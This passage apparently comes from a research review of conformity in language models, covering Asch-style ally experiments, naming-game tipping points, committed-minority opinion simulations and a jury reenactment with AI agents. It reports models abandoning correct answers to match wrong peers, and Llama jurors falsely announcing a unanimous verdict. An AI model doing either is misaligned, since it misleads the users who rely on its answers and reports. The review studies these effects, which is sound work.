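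Of those 960 changes, 349 turned a wrong answer into a right one, 295 turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. A closer comparison with Asch's result uses only the 1,466 cases in which a copy was right at first and stayed right when reconsidering alone. The 295 changes from right to wrong are about 20% of these, although the peers, unlike Asch's, were not always unanimous.

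This control matters more for some models than for others. On the same set of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. The rate also varies with the wording of the request. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

Even the stricter measure probably overstates conformity somewhat. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each science question three times with the same prompt and no peers, 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed. A copy that kept its answer the one time it reconsidered alone might therefore have changed it on another try, even without peers, and some of those changes would have matched a peer's answer by chance.

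## Whether one correct ally frees a language model, from 2025

Asch's students went along with a wrong majority on about 32% of critical trials when they had no ally, and on 5.5% when they had one. If language models responded the same way, one member with the right answer could protect the rest of a group from a wrong majority. Experiments since 2025 have mostly found that an ally helps larger models less than it helped the students, and often has no effect or the opposite effect on smaller ones.

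### An ally with a bad record

In a January 2025 study, Weng and colleagues tested this by dividing the six scripted peers. In the condition closest to Asch's, most of the peers had answered correctly in five earlier rounds and now agreed on a wrong answer, while the dissenters had been wrong in all five rounds and were now right. One question is whether it is plausible that Robert Covington, a basketball player, was called for icing, an ice hockey offence. Five peers call it plausible, and the sixth correctly calls it implausible.

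Three of the five models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and GLM-4-Plus, made fewer errors when the majority was smaller. GPT-4o lost 37.9% of its correct answers when all six peers were wrong and 17.3% when only three were. The other two models did worse when one peer dissented. Qwen2 72B's losses rose from 30.0% to 39.9% of its correct answers, and Llama 3.1 405B's rose from 15.3% to 29.7%.

The ally's bad record might explain these increases. When a question has only two options, an objection from a peer who has always been wrong is evidence for the majority's answer, so a model could reasonably side with the majority more often after hearing it. However, another condition in the same study suggests that models do not track individual records this closely. In that condition, the majority had been wrong before and was now right, while the dissenters had been right before and were now wrong. A model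 that relied on individual records would adopt the dissenters' wrong answers more often as their number grew. Llama 3 70B did the opposite. It lost 69.9% of its correct answers with no dissenters and 32.6% with three.

Weng and colleagues also ran a version in which the peers had no history and the dissenters were chosen at random. In this version, the size of the majority had little effect on Llama 3 70B but a large effect on Qwen2 72B.

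Other early results conflict too. Soffer and colleagues report that *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024), an earlier replication of Asch's experiment, found that most of the models it tested on multiple-choice questions conformed more when they had a single correct ally. In Bellina and colleagues' image experiments, even a small share of correct answers among the peers reduced conformity.

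### One ally among seven peers

In September 2026, Soffer and colleagues published a test closer to Asch's, with 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The seven peers had no history and no group labels, and the ally answered fourth.

On average, the ally made no clear difference. The conformity rate rose from 13.3% to 14.1%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 1.4-point fall to a 3.0-point rise. The effect differed between large and small models. Five of the 12 models conformed more with an ally, all of them with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The largest increases were 9.6 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 4.1 points for Qwen2.5 14B. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less, but only by 0.6 to 3.5 points.

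Soffer and colleagues then increased the number of allies, up to five. The table shows the conformity rate for two models with up to 4 billion parameters, six with 7 to 14 billion and four with 27 billion or more. The last column shows the rate for the smallest models when they reasoned in writing before answering. These figures cover eight of the nine tasks.

| Allies | Wrong peers | Up to 4B | 7B to 14B | 27B and above | Up to 4B, with chain of thought |
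|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 6 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 5 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 9.9% |

The largest models conformed less with every added ally. The others changed little until the third ally, and by the fourth, when most peers were right, they rarely gave the wrong answer. Soffer and colleagues conclude that smaller models abandon a wrong answer once it is outnumbered, rather than as soon as someone contests it. This is only roughly true, because adding the third ally had already cut the smallest models' conformity rate by two fifths, though the wrong answer still led by four votes to three. One of the two smallest models, Llama 3.2 3B, is also unusually conformist.

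A target that had no view of its own and merely counted votes would behave in much the same way. If a question has two options and each peer independently has a 60% chance of being right, an answer that all seven peers give is about 94% likely to be correct. One dissenter lowers this to 88%, a second to 77% and a third to 60%, so the original answer remains the more likely one until a fourth peer dissents. Asch's students, by contrast, could see the lines, and the ally confirmed what they saw. This may be why the first ally helped the larger models, which solve more of the items alone and so more often have a correct answer for an ally to confirm.

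Chain of thought removed most of the harm that an ally did. No model's conformity rate rose by more than 1.2 points with the first ally, and the average fell from 6.7% to 6.0%, although this change was not significant. Among the largest models, the average fell from 2.6% to 1.2%.

In the smallest models, chain of thought also made the decline more gradual, which Soffer and colleagues see as closer to weighing evidence. But once most of the peers were right, these models made more errors with chain of thought than without it. With four allies, they gave the wrong answer on 9.9% of trials with it and 3.5% without. They may sometimes reason their way to the wrong answer and then keep it even when most of their peers disagree.

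### An ally from another group

Soffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with group labels that divided the participants in three ways: Group Blue and Group Green, AI assistants and humans, and the target's own model family and GPT models. The table gives the conformity rate without chain of thought, averaged over the three divisions.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the target's group | Ally from the other group |
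|---|---|---|---|
| From the target's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Models followed a wrong majority from their own group more often when an outsider gave the right answer. They conformed 21.4% of the time, 4.6 points more than with the same majority and no ally. The rate was also 8.1 points higher than without group labels, but part of that increase came from the majority's label. An ally significantly reduced conformity in only one of the four combinations of group labels, when the ally shared the model's group and the majority did not.

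The outsider raised conformity most when the groups were distinguished only by colour, from 16.4% to 22.5%. When the groups were humans and AI assistants, conformity rose from 17.4% to 20.0%. If one human gave the right answer and six AI assistants gave the same wrong one, the models gave that wrong answer slightly more often than if nobody had objected. That result is only just statistically significant, and Soffer and colleagues did not correct for the dozens of comparisons they made. With chain of thought, the human ally lowered conformity from 8.1% to 6.9%.

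Labels had a stronger effect when they described safety credentials. In these trials, the prompt described some participants as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" systems. When the target and the wrong majority both had a credential, an ally without one raised the target's conformity from 23.5% to 35.8% of trials. When the ally had a credential, the majority lacked one and the prompt did not mention the target's status, the ally cut conformity from 6.2% to 1.7%. This is close to the proportional reduction that Asch found.

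Distrusting an "unaligned system" is more reasonable than distrusting Group Green. But a safety credential is no evidence that a peer will answer science questions correctly, so the models were still judging answers by a label that had little to do with the question.

### Group membership in people

Soffer and colleagues compare these results with a human experiment in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, by Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990). The experiment used Asch's task, but the scripted peers were either psychology students, like the participants, or students of ancient history. According to Soffer and colleagues, the conformity rate among people who answered publicly was 58% when the peers were psychology students and 8% when they were ancient history students.

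Soffer and colleagues also give 32% as the rate in that experiment without group labels, but this figure probably comes from Asch. A teaching page, library.tis.today's *Abrams et al (1990)*, describes a design with four groups and two variables and doesn't mention a neutral condition. Another, Psychology Rocks' *Studies of conformity* (2019), attributes the 32% to Asch. If the figure is from Asch, the apparent rise from 32% to 58% is a difference between two experiments conducted decades apart, and may not be due to group membership alone.

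Comparing own-group and other-group majorities directly avoids this problem. Both people and models conformed more to their own group, but the effect was weaker in models. People conformed about seven times as often to their own group as to the other (58% and 8%), and models about twice as often (16.7% and 7.6%). When only a colour distinguished the groups, models conformed about four times as often to their own.

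Abrams and colleagues also found that participants felt less certain when peers from their own group disagreed with them, which points to informational influence. Answering publicly seemed to make participants feel closer to their own group and more distant from the other group, so normative influence probably played a part too.

None of this shows how people respond to an ally from another group. According to Soffer and colleagues, the classic human studies of group membership used only unanimous majorities, so participants had no ally. People might react to an outsider who gives the right answer the same way models do.

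### Limits of the comparison with Asch

The models' low starting rate of conformity does not explain why one ally did not lower the average. If the ally had cut conformity by the same proportion as in Asch's experiment, the models' rate would have fallen from 13.3% to about 2.3%. The smallest models started at 27.8%, close to the human rate, and did not improve with one ally. The low starting rate does make a small benefit harder to detect in the largest models.

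The ally's lack of explanation may matter more. In this experiment, the ally gave only a one-letter answer. In human groups solving puzzles, lone members with the right answer succeeded mainly by explaining it.

The models also met the ally only once, whereas Asch's students heard the ally answer correctly on trial after trial and so had time to come to trust him. Weng and colleagues gave their allies a history of wrong answers. Neither study of language models tested an ally with a record of being right.

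Another possible objection is that the peers are scripted. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises experiments that paste a consensus into the prompt, and repeats an earlier conformity test with live peers whose views the target has to discover in conversation. Scripting matters little for a single vote, but a live ally could also have answered the majority's objections.

Finally, Soffer and colleagues tested no frontier models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did, but they never gave the target an ally.

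### A stronger effect with four peers

A larger study gives a more favourable picture of allies. In August 2026, Zafar Hussain and Kristoffer Nielbo published *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, which tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first answered alone and then saw answers from four scripted peers, who used short sentences such as "I believe it is A". The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer for the wrong one the peers favoured.

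| Questions | Four wrong peers | Three wrong peers and one ally |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Difficult science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 54.8% | 46.0% |
| Short factual answers without options (SimpleQA) | 71.0% | 54.9% |

The ally reduced conformity by about a third on the broad-knowledge questions and by less on the others. This reduction is far smaller than Asch's, but clearly larger than Soffer and colleagues found with one ally. The two studies of models may not disagree, because one ally among four peers is a larger share than one among seven. Two allies among seven are closer to one among four, and they cut conformity by about two fifths in the largest models Soffer and colleagues tested.

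Having fewer wrong peers could explain part of the reduction. A single wrong peer overturned 11.2% of correct answers on the broad-knowledge questions, so each further wrong peer added about 4 points on average. However, Hussain and Nielbo also tested a fourth peer who gave a different wrong answer from the other three. The models kept 76.4% of their correct answers, barely more than the 74.9% they kept against four peers who agreed on a wrong answer. This suggests that the ally helped mainly by giving the right answer. By contrast, in Asch's line experiments, even a dissenter who was wrong could help.

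The peers' manner had less effect than one might expect. Adding a brief and rather empty reason to each wrong answer raised conformity on the broad-knowledge questions by 2.1 points. On every set of questions, at least 21 of the 23 models conformed less when peers claimed to be absolutely certain than when they simply stated an answer. An ally would therefore probably gain little by sounding confident. Hussain and Nielbo did not test whether a real argument would help.

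### Models that ignore their peers

A low conformity rate does not necessarily mean that a model judges its peers' answers well. A model that ignored its peers completely would have a conformity rate of zero, but it would also never learn from a peer who was right. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured two rates:

- Resistance is the share of a model's correct answers that it keeps when all four peers give the same wrong answer.
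- Receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when all four peers give the right one.

On matched samples of the broad-knowledge questions, resistance averaged 74.9% and receptivity 59.6%. Hussain and Nielbo tried five ways of making models less conformist without letting them reason first. Some added an instruction, such as to rely on their own knowledge or to reconsider the question on its merits. Every method that significantly increased resistance also significantly reduced receptivity. On each set of questions, the averages for the five methods and the unaltered prompt lay close to a straight line, which explained 80% to 90% of the variation in resistance.

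The instruction to reconsider raised resistance on the broad-knowledge questions by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. It would improve a model's overall accuracy only if wrong peers contradicted its correct answers more than about twice as often as right peers contradicted its wrong ones. In a group whose members are usually right, the instruction would lower accuracy.

The same trade-off appeared between models. Models that were more accurate when answering alone kept more of their correct answers (a correlation of 0.67) but accepted fewer corrections (−0.42). More capable models may therefore be harder for a lone peer with the right answer to correct. This is an inference, because Hussain and Nielbo measured receptivity with four peers who all agreed, never with one peer whom the others contradicted.

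Chain-of-thought reasoning sometimes improved both rates. In 20 broad-knowledge subjects where a model can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In 37 subjects that depend more on recall, neither rate changed significantly. On the difficult science and short factual questions, reasoning raised resistance but lowered receptivity, much as the instructions had.

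Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects only after noticing the pattern, which weakens the evidence. However, an independent rater who knew only their criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. Their explanation is that a model can tell right peers from wrong ones only if it has evidence that does not come from the peers. Working through a problem provides such evidence only if the model can solve it.

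## Small committed minorities in large populations of models and people, from 2025

A study of a lone persuader needs a live group, unlike the experiments with allies. Researchers have built such groups from dozens of copies of a language model and simulated much larger ones, mostly using a task called the naming game.

In the naming game, members of a population meet in random pairs. Both partners name the same thing without seeing each other's choice. They gain points or money if the names match and lose some if they don't. They then learn each other's choice and move on to new partners. If members keep trying to match their partners, the whole population usually settles on one name as its convention, without anyone having to organize the agreement.

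A convention is stable because anyone who uses another name will nearly always fail to match. Researchers test how stable it is by adding a committed minority, whose members always use the same alternative name, even when they fail to match. The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that gets the whole population to adopt its name.

Committed members are completely consistent, the trait Moscovici emphasized, but in this game they give no reasons, and neither name is correct. Getting someone to switch names changes their prediction of what partners will say, which is a weaker kind of influence than changing their view of the world.

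### A tipping point near 25% in people

Earlier theoretical models had put the critical mass as low as 10%, while studies of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30% to 40%. To measure it, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face, and each pair tried to give it the same name. A match earned each player 10 cents, and a mismatch cost them 10 cents.

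Once a group had settled on a name, several scripted peers began using another one. In five groups, this committed minority made up at most 21% of the group, and it failed every time. By the final round, an average of only 6% of the other members in these groups used the new name. In the other five groups, the minority made up 25% to 31%, and it always won over most of the others. In one case, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

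Centola and colleagues explain the tipping point with a simple model in which people remember the names their last M partners used and choose the most common one. With M set to 12, the model correctly predicted 80% of participants' choices and put the critical mass in large populations at about 24%.

The model also shows why a lone persuader would fail. In a group of 24 with one committed member, each other member has a 1 in 23 chance of meeting that member in any round. The new name becomes the most common in someone's memory only if at least 7 of their last 12 partners used it. Before anyone has converted, the chance of this is about one in five million with one committed member and about 2% with six, or 25% of the group. Each convert then makes further conversions more likely. In this game, unlike in Latane and Wolf's formula, each additional member has more effect than the one before,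 at least until the population tips.

Results from the ten groups narrow the tipping point only to between 21% and 25%, and Centola and colleagues do not expect the same value everywhere. In their model, the critical mass is about 40% when people remember 100 partners. According to *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), it falls below 10% if people like the new name twice as much as the old one. The experiment avoided such preferences by using names that had often become conventions in earlier studies.

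### Conventions that models already favour

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with populations of 24 or 48 copies of a language model. Each copy received the rules and the results of its most recent rounds, usually the last five, and then recommended a letter for "Player 1" to choose. A match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. Every population settled on a single letter when it had ten to choose from, even though the prompt never mentioned a wider population.

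Ashery and colleagues then limited the choice to Q and M. The models showed no significant preference between the two on their first move, but their populations settled on M more often than Q. They did so in all 40 runs with Llama 3 70B, all 40 with Llama 3.1 70B, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 70B, and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This preference came from how the models reacted to mixed results. If a Llama 3.1 agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M next 85% of the time. If it had played Q against M and then M against Q, it chose Q next only 45% of the time. Small differences like this add up over many meetings.

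To measure the critical mass, the researchers filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one letter, then added agents that always played the other. The table shows how many were needed.

| Model | Population | To replace Q with M | To replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
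| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The lowest figure above zero, 2%, represents a single committed agent that switched 47 copies of Llama 3 from Q to M. The convention on Q had been stable without that agent, so the agent caused the change. However, it promoted the letter that Llama 3 populations already favoured, and replacing M with Q took six committed agents. The result also rests on three runs, compared with ten for the other models, and the Llama 3 agents remembered only three rounds.

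Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q for M spontaneously, so an agent promoting M would have seemed to succeed without having had any influence.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to the human result, with a critical mass of 21% in both directions. But the people in the 2018 experiment chose between names that were meant to be equally attractive, and nobody measured whether groups of people develop hidden preferences like the one for M. The difference between models and people may therefore come partly from the names they chose from. Newer models have since replaced all four.

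### Population size and network shape

Running thousands of copies of a model is expensive, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated large populations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They first recorded how likely each of four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) was to choose each of two words after every possible sequence of recent results. The simulated agents then chose according to these probabilities.

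These simulations had no committed agents. GPT-4o agents chose between "African" and "White", and among runs that reached agreement, "African" won 60% with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. The model's own tendencies determine the outcome in large populations, but chance events in the first few rounds can decide it in small ones, which suggests that one persistent member might too.

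Testing one copy of a model alone does not always reveal these tendencies. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more agents leaned towards "gay".

The critical mass also depends on which two conventions compete. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), 3% of a simulated population of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B agents could replace one emotion word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. For another pair of words, the figures were 21% and 29%. Some conventions collapsed without any committed agents, and others withstood a committed group of any size. Fewer than one in ten two-step changes, which went through a third word, required fewer committed agents in total than the direct change.

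In these simulations, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 agents in networks where each could meet only certain others. They used the probabilities recorded earlier for the same four models and eleven pairs of words. They defined the critical mass as the share of committed agents at which the population changed its convention in at least half of the runs. The table gives the median critical mass across word pairs when the committed agents were placed at random, excluding conventions that collapsed by themselves.

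| Model | Favoured word, everyone connected | Favoured word, four neighbours each | Other word, everyone connected | Other word, four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations were easier to tip when each agent had only four neighbours. A likely reason is that one committed agent, though a tiny part of the population, makes up a quarter of each neighbour's contacts. Llama populations using their favoured word were harder to tip with four neighbours, so this is not a general rule.

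The committed agents' positions mattered even more. In a network where a few agents had far more connections than the rest, the median critical mass was 16% when committed agents held random positions, 3% when they held the best-connected positions, and 35% when they held the least connected.

For six of nine word pairs in the networks with uneven connections, 1 to 32 agents in 10,000 were enough to make a Llama population drop the word it did not favour. These counts are too small for the method to measure reliably, but they fit the earlier result with Llama 3, in which one agent succeeded by promoting what the population already favoured.

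### Two fixed agents among fifty

The naming game rewards agreement, but an ordinary discussion of opinions may not. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) had 50 agents running Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model, discuss four political topics for ten rounds. Opinions ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Most agents started at −1, 0 or +1. Each round, they read everyone's opinion and a short justification, then could move by at most one step. Between 0 and 10 agents stayed at +2 throughout but wrote new justifications each round.

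The researchers compared the results with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard formula for how opinions change when people average the views around them:

O_i(k+1) = λ_i × O_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) × Σ_j w_ij × O_j(k)

Here O_i(k) is agent i's opinion after k rounds, and w_ij is the weight agent i gives to agent j, with the weights adding up to 1. The constant λ_i is the weight agent i keeps giving its own starting opinion. Berjawi and colleagues call it "susceptibility to influence", but a higher value makes an agent harder to influence. They set it to 1 for the fixed agents, whose opinions therefore never change, and to ½ for the others.

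With two fixed agents, each of the 48 free agents hears 49 others, of whom two are at +2 and 47 are free. If the free agents' opinions average 0 at the start and each agent weights the others equally, their average x eventually settles where

x = ½ × 0 + ½ × (2 × 2 + 47x) / 49

Multiplying by 98 gives 98x = 4 + 47x, so x = 4/51. Two agents who never give way would therefore move the rest by about 0.08 of a step, and one would move them by 0.04.

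Berjawi and colleagues report 0.10 for two fixed agents, which is close to the calculated value. For ten, they report 0.47, but the same calculation gives 0.34, so their simulation may differ from their description.

The next table shows how far the free agents moved on average. The net effect is the movement with fixed agents minus the movement without them.

| Topic | No fixed agents | Two fixed agents | Net effect of two | Ten fixed agents | Net effect of ten |
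|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 0.25 | +0.23 | 1.49 | +1.47 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.01 | +0.35 | 1.89 | +1.23 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.15 | +0.37 | 1.91 | +1.13 |
| Action on climate change | 0.77 | 0.61 | −0.16 | 1.92 | +1.15 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen model, as reported | −0.05 | 0.10 | +0.15 | 0.47 | +0.52 |

On three topics, the free agents drifted well towards agreement even when no agent was fixed at +2. With two fixed agents, the others moved a full step on vaccines, but the net effect after subtracting this drift was about a third of a step. On climate, the free agents moved less with two fixed supporters of action than with none. This is probably chance variation between runs, but it contradicts the claim that even two fixed agents reliably pull the others their way. With four or more fixed agents, the net effect was positive on every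 topic.

Berjawi and colleagues conclude that language models are more open to minority influence than the classical formula predicts. This conclusion depends on the value they chose for λ. If the free agents gave no weight to their starting opinions (λ = 0), the formula would predict that two fixed agents move them by 0.68 in ten rounds, more than the net effect on any topic, and that even one fixed agent eventually brings everyone to +2. The experiment compared Llama agents only with this formula and included no people, so it can't show whether the agents follow a minority more readily than people do.

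### How much disagreement changes a model's answer

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, measured how an individual model responds to different shares of opposing peers. They told the model that it had previously answered "yes" or "no" to a question, such as one about green energy. They then told it what percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite and asked for a final answer.

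How often a model changed its answer followed an S-shaped curve as more of its peers disagreed. A little opposition had hardly any effect, and then the rate rose steeply over a fairly narrow range of disagreement. Gemini 1.5 Flash typically changed its answer in half of the trials only once more than 70% of its peers disagreed. GPT-4o mini reached that point at 40% to 50%.

The threshold also depended on the type of question and the direction of the change. On questions about attitudes, Gemini switched from "yes" to "no" at 63% opposition and from "no" to "yes" at 93%. On questions about values, switching from "no" to "yes" was easier than the reverse.

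One persuader among ten peers is only 10% opposition, far below either model's threshold. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert describe GPT-4o mini as yielding to a dissenting minority, but that minority was four or five of ten peers. The test also used only percentages, so it does not show what one peer with a good argument could do.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, examined what happens when every member of a group responds to the majority. They gave each agent one of two arbitrary opinions. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of everyone else's opinions and asked it to choose again. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

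P = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

where m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The constant β, which they call the majority force, is zero for an agent that chooses at random and grows as the agent follows the majority more closely.

In a group of 50, β has to be about 2 for the agents to reach full agreement quickly. At that value, an agent whose 49 peers all hold one opinion still chooses the other 1.8% of the time. If one of the 49 dissents, this rises to 2.1%, an increase that would be hard to notice in a single group.

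Majority force weakened in larger groups for most models. Llama 3 70B could reach agreement in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o in groups of up to about 80, and GPT-4 Turbo in groups of up to about 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues call the largest size superhuman because people can maintain only about 200 relationships, an estimate known as Dunbar's number. However, no people took part in their task, and the number of relationships someone can maintain may be a poor guide to how many strangers could agree on a letter when they can see everyone's choice. De Marzo also cautioned, in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), that following a majority is only a basic ingredient of coordination.

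In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) extended the formula to opinions that models are not neutral about. They added a term h for the model's own bias, so the formula becomes ½ × [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

A group can stay on the side its model does not favour if majority force is strong and the model's bias is weak. In one example, 50 Gemma 3 27B agents preferred gender self-identification to classification by biological sex. Adding 35 agents that never changed position reversed the group's preference, and it stayed reversed after those agents left. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 added agents produced no lasting change.

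The 35 agents needed to tip a group make up 41% of a combined population of 85, though the study describes that number as small. People needed a smaller share in the naming game, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

### A single agent below the critical mass

One agent is about 4% of a population of 24 and 2% of a population of 50. Most measured thresholds are well above these shares, so a lone persuader who only repeats a position will usually fail in a large group of models. People would probably respond the same way, but this is an inference from a theoretical model. The smallest committed minority that Centola and colleagues tested was more than 15% of its group.

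In the exceptions among models, where one agent or a handful overturned a convention, those agents promoted the option that the model's populations tended to choose anyway. Someone who sees only the outcome could easily attribute to the persuader's persistence a change that came mostly from the model's bias. To separate the two, an experimenter would have the same agent argue for each side in turn and also run the group without it. Berjawi and colleagues ran groups without the fixed agents, but those agents always held the position +2, so they never argued for the other side.

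Percentages from large populations may also mislead in small groups. One member of a group of four makes up 25% of it, the share that succeeded among people in the naming game, but the other three still outnumber that member whenever all four talk. In the naming game, members meet in pairs, so a few chance meetings in a row can make a minority's name look like the common one. A lone persuader can't benefit from chance in this way in a small discussion group, where everyone reads every contribution, but can argue their case.

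## One dissenter in a discussion among language models, 2026

A committed agent in the naming game can only repeat its choice, but a dissenter in a discussion can also give reasons and answer objections, and its first convert can help it win over the rest. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) had language models hold such a discussion by reenacting the jury's deliberations in *Twelve Angry Men*.

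### A jury of twelve agents

Each of twelve agents played one of the film's jurors, who must decide whether an 18-year-old stabbed his father to death. Each agent's prompt contained the case file, with eight items of evidence, and a description of its juror's occupation, biases, way of speaking and likely arguments. The descriptions had eleven jurors first vote guilty and only Juror 8 vote not guilty. Juror 8's description also included most of the film's counter-arguments, such as that a passing train would have drowned out what a witness claimed to have heard.

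Another language model chose the next speaker, following rules that kept giving the dissenter a turn. All the jurors voted after every 12 turns. A run ended with a verdict if they were unanimous, and with a hung jury if three votes in a row brought no change.

GPT-4o played all the jurors in nine runs and Llama-4-Scout in the other nine, with three runs for each of three conditions. Newer models had superseded both by late 2026. The baseline used the prompts described above. The second condition added an instruction to weigh all the evidence fairly and to change position if a counter-argument was sound. The third left out the assigned votes, so that the jurors formed their own view of the evidence.

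| Condition | Starting votes | Vote changes per run, GPT-4o | Vote changes per run, Llama-4-Scout | Outcome of six runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 to 1, assigned | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6 hung |
| Instruction to keep an open mind | 11 to 1, assigned | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6 hung |
| No assigned votes | Jurors' own | 0.7 | 3.3 | 5 hung, 1 acquittal |

Seventeen of the 18 runs ended in a hung jury. The one acquittal, by a Llama jury without assigned votes, took only six vote changes. At least six of the twelve jurors must therefore have favoured acquittal when they first voted, so the acquittal was not the work of a lone dissenter. All 12 runs that started with eleven jurors against one ended in a hung jury.

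Human juries behave very differently. In Devine and colleagues' counts, juries of twelve that started with a single dissenter nearly always returned the majority's verdict. In Ersoz's juries, neither the dissenter nor the majority won the other over.

The prompts probably explain why the dissenter held out. Juror 8's description calls him "unshakeable", so the only likely outcomes were acquittal and a hung jury. He is more like Nemeth and Wachtler's scripted juror, who could not give in either, than an ordinary human holdout. The prompts also describe Juror 3 as certain of the boy's guilt and Juror 10 as uninterested in the evidence, so either could block an acquittal however well the dissenter argued.

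GPT-4o's juries averaged no more than one change of vote per run, although other jurors should have been easier to persuade. Juror 9 is even described as the first to side with Juror 8.

Llama's higher counts are hard to interpret because they include changes in both directions and repeated changes by the same juror. Llama agents also tended to end the scene on their own by announcing a unanimous verdict that the jury had not reached, writing stage directions for leaving the room, or adding "THE END". These agents were at least partly continuing a film script, so their votes are weaker evidence of how they respond to arguments.

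### Rigid models or rigid roles

Ersoz attributes the difference between the two models to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. Ersoz describes GPT-4o as having had heavy RLHF and Llama-4-Scout as having had light RLHF. On this account, heavy RLHF rewards consistency, so a model that has taken a position in character will not abandon it. The main evidence is that the instruction to keep an open mind tripled Llama's vote changes (5, 5 and 8 in the three runs) but did not change GPT-4o's average.

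Comparing two models cannot settle the matter, because GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout also differ in developer, size, architecture and training data, and OpenAI has not published the details of its RLHF, as Ersoz acknowledges. Three runs per condition are also very few. Even if every Llama run with the instruction had more vote changes than every baseline run, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in 20. In the baseline condition, the difference between the models is only six vote changes against three.

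Capability could explain GPT-4o's rigidity just as well as training could. Ersoz rules out capability, reasoning that a more capable model should be more flexible, but in Hussain and Nielbo's study the more accurate models were also harder to correct. Comparing versions of a single model with different amounts of RLHF would be a much better test.

In Hao and colleagues' experiment, copies of GPT-4o changed nearly half their answers after seeing one another's, so the model is not rigid in every setting. The hung juries more likely resulted from the assigned characters and votes than from anything permanent in the model.

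Groups of language models usually end in agreement when they aren't given characters to play. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same model discuss multiple-choice questions for twelve rounds. They tested three small open-weight models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B). Of the groups that disagreed at the start, 94% to 99% were unanimous by the last round.

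*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports even faster agreement in a more varied group. Seven models from seven providers judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct, first separately and then in three rounds of debate. After one round of debate, only two cases remained in which a single vote could have decided the outcome, so objections hardly lasted long enough for anyone to answer them.

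### What happens to a correct minority

Ersoz's runs cannot show whether being right helps a dissenter, because the fictional murder has no known correct verdict. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked minorities that had the correct answer through debates on six sets of questions, from financial calculations to ethical judgements. The agents were open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. They answered separately, then exchanged answers, explanations and confidence scores for up to five rounds. In most set-ups, a moderator chose among their answers if they still disagreed.

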